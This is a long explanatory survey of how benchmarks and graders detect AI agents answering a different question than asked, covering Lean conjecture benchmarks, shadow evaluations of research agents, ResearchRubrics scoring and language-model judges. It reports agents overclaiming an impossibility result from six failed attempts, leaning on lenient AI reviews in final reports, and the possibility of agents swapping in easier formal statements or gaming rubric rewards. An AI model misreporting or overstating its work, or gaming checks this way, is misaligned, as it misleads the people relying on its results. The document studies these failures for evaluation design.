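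The 291 are only the mistakes that people found and fixed. To estimate the error rate, the maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a proof could have received undeserved credit. The maintainers call 14% a lower bound. The set contained solved problems, textbook results and simple test statements but no open conjectures, so the rate for open conjectures could differ.

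### Fixing the question beforehand

Like a trial registration, an encoded statement fixes the question before anyone has an answer, but it is difficult to encode the question correctly. *Formal Conjectures* requires a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors also test each new definition by adding and proving simple facts that should follow from it. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, an automated prover, to look for proofs and disproofs of the statements. When they inspect its successes by hand, they mostly find faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a useful warning sign, and any result on an open conjecture prompts a manual check that the statement is faithful.

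*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, selected the problems. Some were not well posed and could be read as several different questions, so he chose the reading that best captured the problem's "spirit", which was usually the hardest. Fifty of the Lean statements came from *Formal Conjectures*, and where a problem had several, Bloom chose between them. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.

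A program called Comparator then compares each submitted proof with the stored statement. It accepts a proof only if the statement is identical and every definition it depends on is unchanged. This prevents an agent from swapping the question for an easier one or redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Comparator can't detect whether the stored statement is itself wrong. Checking that relies largely on Bloom's judgement and on the contributors to *Formal Conjectures*. Bloom knows the problems unusually well, but another expert might have chosen a different version of some of them.

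Choosing the hardest reading also guards against the bias in Aletheia's results, where misreadings made problems easier and so produced more successes. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five solutions, but he and Adamczewski describe these as placeholders until experts have studied the proofs properly.

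### Evidence from late 2026

These benchmarks pose their problems in Lean, so they don't measure how often newer agents misread a problem written in words. They do show that people still have to work out which question a formal proof has answered. AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for Lean proofs, attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. *Formal Conjectures* credits it with resolving nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count nine statements from seven problems and consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

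Problem 741 was one of the doubtful ones, because part of it depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set is the share of whole numbers that belong to it, but for some sets this share never settles on a single value. Mathematicians then use the upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, or the lower density, the lowest such level. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Lean can certify each answer only for the meaning of "density" that someone has encoded.

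A much larger claim has raised the same issue. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. According to the proof, solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Formal Conjectures* says this establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problem. Liu objects that the result is not about the unforced problem, and reports a dispute over whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. OpenAI took its statement from *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes such as notation, so it did not write the question to suit its proof. But the people who encoded the statement earlier could still have made a mistake.

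## Two unpublished studies: the question's own authors grade the agent

The mathematicians who graded Aletheia's proofs had to search old papers to learn what Erdős had meant. If the person who posed a question is alive and willing, an evaluator can ask them instead. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study.

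Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Their findings were not online, so the agents could not look them up. The papers' authors wrote the briefs, taking care not to hint at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough to answer the questions.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, graphics processors for experiments, and web access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the team granted after the agents submitted drafts that got a "weak reject" in their own reviews. The team also told the agents to rewrite their papers to be easier to understand, because the first versions were inscrutable.

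### The scores and the reasons for them

The "Personas" question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The "TabPFN" question was how to detect when a certain kind of prediction model has become unreliable. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the agent's Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed its TabPFN paper.

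| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers praised the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They objected mainly to what the agents did next. Africa thought the Personas agent had hand-picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason. He also said its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. Nguyen thought the TabPFN agent had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a few failed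 attempts, and that its one positive contribution repeated earlier work. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

These reasons mostly concern poor research, not a changed question. The review form follows the one NeurIPS uses. Reviewers write a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the paper's authors, give the scores in the table, and judge whether the paper states its limitations. None of the scores measures whether the paper answered the question in the brief. A conference doesn't need such a score, because researchers choose their own questions and there is no brief to compare the paper with. An excellent paper could earn a 6 even if it answered a different question, and keeping to the question wouldn't prevent a poor paper from earning a 1. The scores of 2 and 1 therefore measure overall quality and are weak evidence about question drift.

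The most direct remark about the question came from Africa, in a side comment that he said he would not put in a real review. He wrote that the Personas paper "basically misses the point of our paper". For his team, the point was to obtain a space of traits that researchers could optimise over, or draw from, when training future personas, and to search that space without supervision.

The agent could hardly have known this. Its brief asked for a method for shifting a model's behaviour by changing its weights, evidence on whether the resulting traits are independent or can be combined, and at least one test of their effect on behaviour the agent had not trained for. According to Africa's summary, the agent attempted all three but failed to produce the harmful behaviour it set out to study. A checker comparing the paper with the brief item by item might have passed it as relevant but weak.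 Africa could see that the paper fell short of the intended question because he knew what the brief had left out.

### The detector that the TabPFN agent did not build

Prior-fitted networks (PFNs), of which TabPFN is the best known, make predictions from tables of data. Most models learn a task by adjusting their weights, but a PFN takes labelled examples together with the new cases and predicts the new labels in one pass. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict which patients will return within a month. If the patients change, which is an example of distribution shift, the predictions may get worse, and the hospital will not find out until the month is over.

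The agent's brief was to "design, theoretically justify, and empirically validate" a detector. Given the PFN, a labelled batch of normal data and an unlabelled batch of new data, the detector should raise an alarm if the model's accuracy was materially worse on the new batch, but ignore harmless changes such as a switch of units. The agent could use the model's internal workings. Any solution had to depend on something particular to PFNs, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on an ordinary model.

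The agent considered and rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then committed to a paper reporting a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues say that the agent "reframed the goal" and argued that no such detector could exist. Nguyen's review gives enough detail to compare the paper with the brief.

| The brief asked for | The paper offered |
|---|---|
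| An alarm whenever accuracy falls materially | A claim that one kind of harmful shift is undetectable |
| A method that depends on features particular to PFNs | A claim that using the model's internals brings no advantage over general methods |
| A working, tested detector | A general test that uses only the model's predictions |
| A calibrated alarm | Two incompatible descriptions of the rule that triggers the alarm |

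The first claim is partly right. In "concept shift", the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers change. For example, a bank's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as last year, while more of them default. A detector given only unlabelled applications receives the same kind of data in both years, so it cannot detect that accuracy has fallen. Taken literally, the brief required something no detector can do in every case, and a good report would have included that limitation.

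The second claim is much weaker. The agent had tried signals such as the model's attention to its labelled examples, and found that they did not help. Nguyen agreed from his own experience that these signals don't work, but he called the inference that no detector can exist "proof by example". One working detector would have answered the brief, but ruling out all detectors takes an argument that covers every possible signal, which the agent's six failures don't provide.

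On synthetic data, the general test scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and did better than two published methods, Detectron and D3M. On real shifts it scored 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with the other two methods there. Nguyen also thought the test was either identical to one earlier method or a fraction of another, but he could not tell which because the paper described it inconsistently.

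### Drift or a badly supported answer?

If someone asks for a detector, "it can't be done" is an answer, provided the agent can prove it. By this reading, the TabPFN paper answered the right question but failed to support its answer. Correcting the claim to "these six signals did not help" would make it true but leave the original question open.

The general test is closer to question drift, because it drops the condition the brief treated as central. It uses only a model's predictions, so it can work on ordinary models too. Still, the change seems to have been visible to the reader. Nguyen had no difficulty separating the negative findings from the general test in his summary, and he called the paper's honesty commendable. An asker who read the paper would know the agent had not built the detector.

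On this evidence, the run is better described as a badly supported negative answer with a declared reformulation than as question drift. That judgement depends on Nguyen's account, because the team withheld the agent's TabPFN paper and detailed logs while the original study remained unpublished. The team treats the reframed goal as a failure to backtrack, meaning to abandon a failing approach and start again. It reserves "instruction drift" for ignored working rules, such as page limits and the time set aside for exploration.

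The experiment's design may also have pushed the agent towards this outcome, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have led it to write up a negative result, though they think a human researcher would have changed course much earlier. The requirement does not explain the sweeping conclusion, since the agent could have reported six failures in its paper and left the question open. But the agent had also been told to aim for a top conference, where an impossibility result is valued more highly than a list of failures. Giving the agent the same brief with permission to report "no solution found" would help to separate these explanations.

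The team reran the TabPFN question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent improved on the earlier run by registering its hypotheses in advance and finding a real dataset with a natural shift. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, made no novel contribution and again reported a negative finding. The second negative result could reflect a habit the two models share, the difficulty of the question, or the requirement to submit something. The study gives no expert scores for this run.

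### AI reviewers found many of the same faults

While writing, the Opus agents could send their drafts to several AI reviewers. One was a subagent, a separate copy of the model that received only the finished paper and the NeurIPS form. The others were outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews made many of the same criticisms as the experts. On TabPFN, it objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's main objection. On Personas, it noticed that the agent had hand-picked the traits and questioned the word-counting measure, as Africa did.

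The experts put the damaging faults first, while the subagent listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. The subagent was also more generous overall, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

The Stanford tool was even more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports, although the other reviewers were far more critical. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a 2026 study that also used the tool, warns against relying on it alone.

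The agents usually responded to criticism by adding caveats or claiming less, and rarely by designing a better experiment. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Review can encourage drift in this way because narrower claims are easier to support, so a paper can seem to improve as it moves further from the question. The subagent could not have detected this drift because it never saw the brief.

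Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might help identify good research, since the AI reviewers reliably rejected these drafts. They add that their experiment cannot establish this, because both papers deserved rejection. A program that rejected every paper would have done just as well. To find out whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work, someone would have to give them papers that experts accept and count how many they reject.

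Cohen's kappa wouldn't help here either. If the experts and the AI reviewer both reject every paper, the agreement expected by chance is 100%, and the formula gives (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), which is undefined. The fifteen rounds also don't add much, because the drafts were successive versions of the same two papers. The same difficulty arose with the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer, which rejected all seven of that system's manuscripts.

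### Are a question's authors good judges of the answer?

The original authors had spent months on the questions, and their reviews drew on that work. Nguyen knew which signals had failed in his own work and which earlier methods the agent's test resembled. A conference reviewer with a few hours and a different speciality might have missed both. The authors also know what they meant to ask, which helps more in detecting question drift than knowing the field does.

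But the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think these biases are unlikely to have changed the verdicts, because the papers were unambiguously poor. They published the reviews and have invited other experts to judge the material they can release.

The reply is convincing for faults that anyone can check, such as contradictory descriptions of a method or papers over the nine-page limit. The reviewers' praise for the agents' first hypotheses also suggests that they were not simply hostile to other people's ideas. The reply is less convincing for Africa's remark that the agent had missed the point, because it is hard to tell whether that remark reflects his knowledge of the intended question or his attachment to his own paper. A second expert could help only if the authors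 had written down beforehand what they wanted.

They had not written any grading criteria specific to the two questions. *Into the Unknown*, a later benchmark in which a paper's original author supplies the research direction, describes what appears to be this study and points out that authors graded the attempts only after the submissions existed. A list of expert criteria, such as the rubrics in ResearchRubrics, would at least show which expectations came before the results.

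Some of the evaluators also had a stake in the outcome. Stephan Rabanser co-wrote the original TabPFN study, helped review the agent's work and belonged to the core team that ran the experiment. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and the agents' failure fits that view. The study discloses all this. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say in their accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", who would expect a different result.

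### How much conference verdicts vary

Having the original authors grade the agent avoids some of the randomness of ordinary peer review. NeurIPS measured that randomness in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

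An invented example shows how the last two figures fit together. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers, but only 12 papers are on both lists. Each committee then rejects 12 of the 24 papers the other accepted, so they disagree on 24 papers in total. Both reject the remaining 64. Their raw agreement is 76%, but they would agree on about 64% by chance because each rejects most papers, so kappa is only about 0.34.

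In the same example, the second committee also rejects 64 of the 76 papers (84%) that the first one rejects. Rejections are more consistent than acceptances, mainly because there are so many of them. The verdicts on the two agents' papers are probably more reliable than a typical rejection, because the scores were very low and the reviewers felt confident. If an agent's paper had scored a 3 or a 4, a single author's judgement would have been much weaker evidence.

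These experiments tested whether experts agree on accepting a paper, not whether they agree that it answers a given question. The shadow evaluations give no figure for that either, because the study prints only one completed review for each paper.

### Newer models

Two papers and a handful of runs are too few to estimate a rate of drift, and the models are no longer the latest. A better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and working rules, might also change the result. Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, said in a *Nature* news story that a more restrictive harness could easily have fixed some of the problems (available in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026). The run in Codex suggests that changing the software alone is not enough, but the team spent less effort refining that set-up.

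Kapoor said in the same story that the team was testing better models and collecting more papers. The study names GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for the next runs, but no results from them seem to have appeared yet.

The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique that would match the gains from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains. Because the target was a fixed measure of performance, an agent that switched to another question would have scored badly, but we can't tell from the 15% figure how many did.

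## ResearchRubrics: expert checklists for research reports

A rubric is a set of grading criteria written in advance, which the two shadow evaluations lacked. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 101 research briefs and used them to grade reports from three commercial deep-research agents. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The project took more than 2,800 hours of human work.

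### From brief to checklist

The briefs resemble questions that people ask research agents, on subjects from consumer purchases to history and machine learning. Each brief has 20 to 43 criteria, with 2,593 across all the briefs. People wrote all the criteria without drafts from a language model.

Three people worked on each brief. One drafted the brief and its rubric, another sent back comments until both were good enough, and a third reviewed the result independently and made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call all three "experts", meaning people with a strong STEM background who are skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, though they were not necessarily specialists.

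In the paper's illustration, the first draft of a brief asks in misspelled English whether social media is good or bad for us. The final version asks for an analysis of whether social media's overall impact on society has been more beneficial or detrimental, and tells the agent to weigh the good and bad effects in each main area of society. The paper prints three of the criteria:

- The report identifies at least five areas of society, such as mental health or politics (+5).
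- It mentions policy or regulatory responses in at least one area (+3).
- It makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations (−4).

The same people wrote and revised the brief and the rubric together, so the rubric should reflect the intended question better than one written by an outsider. However, the asker wanted an overall verdict, and a report could earn all eight points from these three criteria without giving one. The rest of the rubric may well include a criterion for this.

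Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and a response that fails one is considered "fundamentally flawed". Criteria with smaller weights are optional. Negative weights penalise faults that the rubric's writers expected, such as factual errors and off-topic tangents. A weight of −5 is for errors that invalidate a report's reasoning or make it harmful, while −1 is for minor problems, including tangents and weaknesses of style. A report that goes off topic may therefore lose only one point, and only if the rubric's writers expected that particular tangent.

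### Which criteria concern the question

Sharma and colleagues sort the criteria into six categories.

| Category | Share of criteria | What it checks | Bears on question drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | Points a well-informed reader would expect without asking | Sometimes |
| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | Every point the brief asks for | Yes |
| Synthesis | 15.8% | Connecting sources instead of listing facts | No |
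| Communication | 7.8% | Clarity, organisation and tone | No |
| Instruction following | 5.8% | Format, tone and exclusions | Sometimes |
| References | 3.5% | Relevant citations that support the claims | No |

About 73% of the criteria belong to the three categories that can relate to drift, but far fewer would detect it. Explicit requirements are the most useful. If the brief is "compare X and Y and recommend one", a report that recommends neither fails a criterion. Implicit requirements come closest to the intended question because they cover what the asker wanted but did not write. But a report can fail one without drifting. In the paper's example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs. A report that omits them is incomplete, but it still explains the treatment. Instruction-following criteria help when the instruction limits the subject, for example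 by excluding a topic, but not when it sets the tone.

A report can satisfy every criterion for synthesis, communication and references while answering a different question from the one asked. Good citations don't guarantee a high overall score either. Sharma and colleagues found citation accuracy of 90% for Perplexity's agent and 81% for Gemini's, yet Gemini's reports met considerably more of the criteria.

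A language model grades each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The grading prompt printed in the paper contains the report and one criterion, with its category and weight, but not the brief. The model therefore can't detect that a report answers a different question unless a criterion restates the original one. A report on how governments regulate social media could easily identify five areas of society and earn the full five points. To catch the change, the rubric needs a criterion such as "concludes whether social media's overall impact on society has been more beneficial or more detrimental".

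### How a high total hides a missed question

The score for a report is

S = (sum of wᵢ × mᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partially satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. A report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 100%.

In the social media illustration, a report meets the first criterion, misses the second and partly shows the fault in the third. It scores (5 + 0 − 2) / 8, or 37.5%. Sharma and colleagues also score reports with two verdicts, treating "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This method, which they describe as strict, is strict for positive criteria but removes the penalty for a partial fault, so the same report scores 5/8, or 62.5%.

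This formula is a poor check for question drift. Suppose a user asks whether a drug reduces deaths among people over 65, and the report instead explains how well the drug lowers their blood pressure. The rubric has ten 3-point criteria on matters such as dosage, side effects and trial quality, and the report meets all ten. It fails the only other criterion, which gives 5 points for addressing whether the drug reduces deaths. The report still scores 30/35, or 86%.

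| Invented rubric | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 3-point criteria met, central 5-point criterion missed | 30 of 35 | 86% |
| The same, with a 5-point penalty for answering another question | 25 of 35 | 71% |
| Twenty-five 3-point criteria met, central 5-point criterion missed | 75 of 80 | 94% |

Even with the largest possible penalty, the report scores higher than the average score of any system Sharma and colleagues tested. Longer rubrics make the problem worse. The last row has about as many criteria as the benchmark's average rubric. With ten other criteria, the central one would need a weight of 30, six times the maximum, for missing it to reduce the score to 50%.

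Calling the central criterion mandatory does not affect the score, because the formula uses only the criterion's weight. Two optional 3-point criteria together are worth more. Sharma and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that a score of 60% might mean "dangerous gaps in core requirements" or just a lack of polish. They compare failures on mandatory and optional criteria, but do not report how many reports met every mandatory one.

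The checklist therefore needs a separate pass-or-fail item for the central question, which the grader reports apart from the total. For the drug report, the result would be "does not answer the question; 30 of 30 on the other criteria". The person who asked could still use the material on side effects but would know that the main answer was missing.

How graders combine their results can also change which agent looks best. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) is a benchmark of 70 consulting tasks, with 210 reports from three agents. OpenAI's o3 had the best strict score, 61.4, and the fewest criteria graded zero, with 35 compared to 62 for Claude and 74 for Gemini. But Gemini most often passed every automatic check, on 14.3% of tasks, and won the most head-to-head comparisons. Someone who mainly wants to avoid serious failures would therefore choose a different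 agent from someone who wants the best chance of a perfect report.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a pass-or-fail rule to parts of Chinese financial research reports. If a rubric requires a comparison between a company and named competitors, and the report uses the industry average instead, the report gets zero for that comparison, however much other detail it provides. The rule penalises replacing one analysis with another, which is close to question drift on a small scale.

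But language models don't apply the rule consistently. One judge found substitutions in 262 of 25,164 checks, and another found them in 151. They agreed 99.0% of the time because substitutions were rare, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39. These figures imply that both judges found a substitution in only about 80 of the same checks. A person should confirm any verdict that can fail a whole report by itself.

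### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested the agents on all 101 briefs in 2025.

| Agent | Score with three verdicts | Score with two verdicts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 7,519 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 6,270 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 1,829 |

ResearchRubrics states that implicit reasoning and synthesis together account for 45–50% of all failures. But in its chart, implicit requirements alone account for 45–49%, and synthesis for another 25–29%. The six categories' shares add up to more than 100% because each category's average includes only the briefs that have criteria in that category.

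Implicit requirements account for 45–49% of failures, but they also make up 39% of the criteria. Most of these failures involved optional criteria, so the agents were typically leaving out something useful that nobody had asked for. Explicit requirements account for 24–29% of failures, close to their share of the criteria. These failures are more relevant to question drift, but they also include reports that tried to answer the question and got it wrong, so none of these percentages measures how often reports drift.

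The highest published score appears to be 79.83%, reported by the Chinese company Meituan in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). In its system, several agents plan the report, others research and write the sections in parallel, and the assembled draft is then edited. Meituan ran the test itself, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and its system scored 5.62 points more than the best of the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude research products. Its score is about 12 points higher than the best 2025 result if partial credit counted, and 18 points higher if it didn't.

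Newer models don't necessarily score higher. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them with only a search tool and a page reader. Kimi K3 scored 58.0%, GPT-5.6-luna 56.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 51.5%. The paper lists these beside the two-verdict scores from 2025, in which Gemini's product scored 61.5%. If the grading was the same, the software that plans, searches and writes may matter as much as the model.

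Developers also use rubrics to train agents. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model for the weighted share of criteria its reports met. Its score on ResearchRubrics rose from 33.0% to 50.3%, although they trained it on other rubrics. Such a reward has the same weakness as the benchmark's total. The report on blood pressure would earn 0.86 out of 1, so a model could learn to meet the easier criteria and neglect the central question. The rise in scores does not show whether this happened.

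### Longer reports score higher

The three agents rank in the same order by report length as by score. Among reports by the same agent, longer ones also tend to score higher. With three verdicts, the correlation between length and score is about 0.28 for Gemini and 0.24 for OpenAI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Gemini, differences in length therefore account for about 8% of the variation in scores. The correlation for Perplexity is 0.17, which could be due to chance.

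Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for why longer reports tend to score higher. A longer report may contain more of the required information, or the judge may favour length even when it is checking one specific criterion. They say that testing this would require changing a report's length while keeping its information the same.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 30 of their financial reports. They made each report 40% longer by adding irrelevant text or repeating paragraphs, and found no detectable rise in scores. With so few reports, the test only rules out gains of more than about 3 points. They also deleted the passages that answered one analytical question. One judge's average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, and the other's from 0.57 to 0.19. This suggests that the judges mostly responded to content.

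But agents rarely pad reports with unrelated text. They are more likely to add material on neighbouring questions, which Wang and colleagues did not test. A long report on blood pressure may meet the central criterion with one paragraph on deaths, even though its summary and conclusion are about blood pressure. The central criterion should therefore apply to what the report concludes, so that mentioning the subject isn't enough. A penalty for tangents could also help, but at −1 it would be smaller than the credit most extra sections could earn.

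### How well the judges agree with people

Nine experts graded 303 reports, three for each brief. Sharma and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with those of three language models. The table gives the range of macro F1 across the three agents' reports.

| Judge | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

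Part of the drop in the last column comes from adding a third verdict. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. The judges clearly do better than that in both columns, but they have trouble deciding what counts as partial satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing better between reports. The benchmark's best-known result, 67.7%, nevertheless uses partial credit. Grading is more reliable for the 61.5% result, which uses two verdicts.

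ResearchRubrics also states that the judges remain at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people, but it gives no figure for human agreement and doesn't explain how it was measured. This makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judges and how much from criteria that people also interpret differently.

The figures cover criteria of every kind, so a judge could score 0.76 overall and still do badly on the few that concern the central question. Sharma and colleagues find it reassuring that only about 38–42% of the disagreements involve mandatory criteria when the judge chooses between two verdicts. But they don't say what share of all criteria are mandatory. If that share is below 38%, the judges disagree with people more often on mandatory criteria than on optional ones.

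The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Many criteria include short examples, such as "mental health, relationships, politics" after a requirement to cover areas of society. Sharma and colleagues had a language model remove the examples and compared the results. The examples improved agreement slightly. Sharma and colleagues report gains of 3–4% with two verdicts and 2–3% with three, and the differences in their table are 1.2 to 2.8 points with two verdicts and 2.5 to 3.6 with three.

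Sharma and colleagues also asked a language model to improve each criterion by adding definitions, examples and any missing information, in one sentence of about 100 words. Agreement fell by 19 to 22 points with two verdicts and by 15 to 19 with three. The two-verdict scores of 0.51 to 0.56 are close to what random guessing could achieve. They think the additions changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. This is plausible because they told the model to keep the original requirement but also add whatever was missing, and a judge may fail a report that lacks one of the additions.

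On this evidence, a team can't safely rely on a model to turn a brief into a checklist. But the experiment used only one rewriting prompt, which encouraged long criteria, and a newer model or a request for brevity might do better. A person can also check one central criterion against the brief much more quickly than a whole rubric.

### Whose reading of the question?

A rubric reflects how its writers read the brief, so it may penalise a report based on a different but reasonable reading. In one of the paper's examples of a vague request, someone wants a career with "strong future growth". Growth could mean more jobs or rising pay. If the rubric's writer took it to mean pay, a good report on the number of jobs would lose points for answering the wrong question, even though the asker might have been happy with it.

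About 17% of the briefs in ResearchRubrics leave at least three important factors unspecified. Gemini averaged 63.0% on these and 71.2% on the most fully specified briefs. The vague briefs may be harder, or Gemini may more often have interpreted them in ways the rubric did not allow. Perplexity's agent did about equally well on both, so vagueness does not lower every agent's score.

Sharma and colleagues do not address the objection directly, but their method partly answers it. The rubrics do not compare reports with a single model answer, so they leave room for different conclusions. The grading prompt specifies that lists of examples are not exhaustive. Three people approved each rubric, which should remove the most idiosyncratic criteria.

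Although three people approved the rubric, the second and third experts worked from someone else's draft, so these weren't three independent readings. Sharma and colleagues raise the same concern about other benchmarks, where people review rubrics written by language models and the draft may influence them. A better test would be to have several people write rubrics separately for the same brief and see whether the same reports pass.

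Wang and colleagues provide related evidence that scores depend on the choice of expert. They collected 3,079 financial reports by professional analysts, grouped them into 99 types of research and listed the questions that analysts repeatedly addressed in each type. A single report typically covered only 54% of the questions for its type. When they graded agents only on the questions covered by the report from which they had derived the task, scores rose by 10.5 points on average. Grading on the same number of randomly selected questions raised scores by only 1.2 points.

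The ranking of the ten agents also changed. Wang and colleagues measure this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.60 between the ranking from the single reports and the ranking from the full list, compared with 0.81 for the random selections. Some of these differences come from the kind of report, since a review of past results covers less than a study of a whole company. The analysts also wrote about different companies, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would disagree about the same brief.

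Wang and colleagues draw on many experts. Ten reports of one type covered 96% of that type's questions on average. This makes the rubric less dependent on one person, but also less tied to what the asker wants to know. An investor who wants to know only whether a company can repay its debts doesn't need everything analysts usually discuss, yet a report that answered only that question would score badly. A pooled rubric is useful for checking whether a report is thorough. To check for drift, the asker should write or approve the central criterion, preferably before the agent starts work.

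A rubric of this kind also gives the same verdict whether or not a report discloses that it changed the question. If there are no data on deaths among people over 65, for example, a report may explain this and use blood pressure instead. It would still fail the central criterion, and the grader would have to record the disclosure separately.

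## Language-model judges compared with experts

Teams usually have a language model grade long reports because experts are slow and expensive. The model's verdict on whether a report has drifted from the original question depends heavily on how the team words the grading task. Published figures for agreement between models and experts depend just as heavily on how the researchers collected the experts' opinions.

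### Three ways to set the task

The simplest way to use a language-model judge is to give it the brief and the report and ask whether the report answers the brief. This takes one call to the model, but a single verdict can mix several qualities, which *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls "criterion conflation". For example, a report might get a yes partly because it is thorough. The paper's software for rubric grading therefore puts each criterion to the model in a separate call and requires a short explanation of each verdict. A drifted report may also repeat the brief in its introduction, and the judge may accept that as evidence that the rest of the report follows the brief.

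The second way is to compare the parts of the question one by one. The judge lists the population, treatment, comparison and outcome twice, once from the brief and once from the report's conclusion. For example, a brief might ask whether daily aspirin prevents heart attacks in healthy adults.

| Part | Brief | Report's conclusion | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with no history of heart disease | Adults with a history of heart disease | No |
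| Treatment | Daily aspirin | Daily aspirin | Yes |
| Comparison | No aspirin | No aspirin | Yes |
| Outcome | Heart attacks | Heart attacks | Yes |
| Period | Not stated | Five years | Cannot tell |

A person can check this table in a minute and see exactly what changed. The judge needs the last verdict because briefs leave so much out. Autorubric includes a "cannot assess" option for such cases, and the team using it must decide how that verdict affects the score. A judge can also be too strict. With trial outcomes, Llama 3 rejected two thirds of the genuine matches once the prompt required every component.

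In the third design, the judge sees only the report and writes down the question the report seems to answer. A second step compares that question with the brief. The brief's wording can influence the judge's reading only if the report quotes it, so it is safer to show the judge just the evidence and conclusions, without the title and introduction.

### When two questions look alike

The best-known version of the third design is the answer-relevancy score in RAGAS, a 2023 toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A language model reads the answer and generates n questions that it could be answering. The score is

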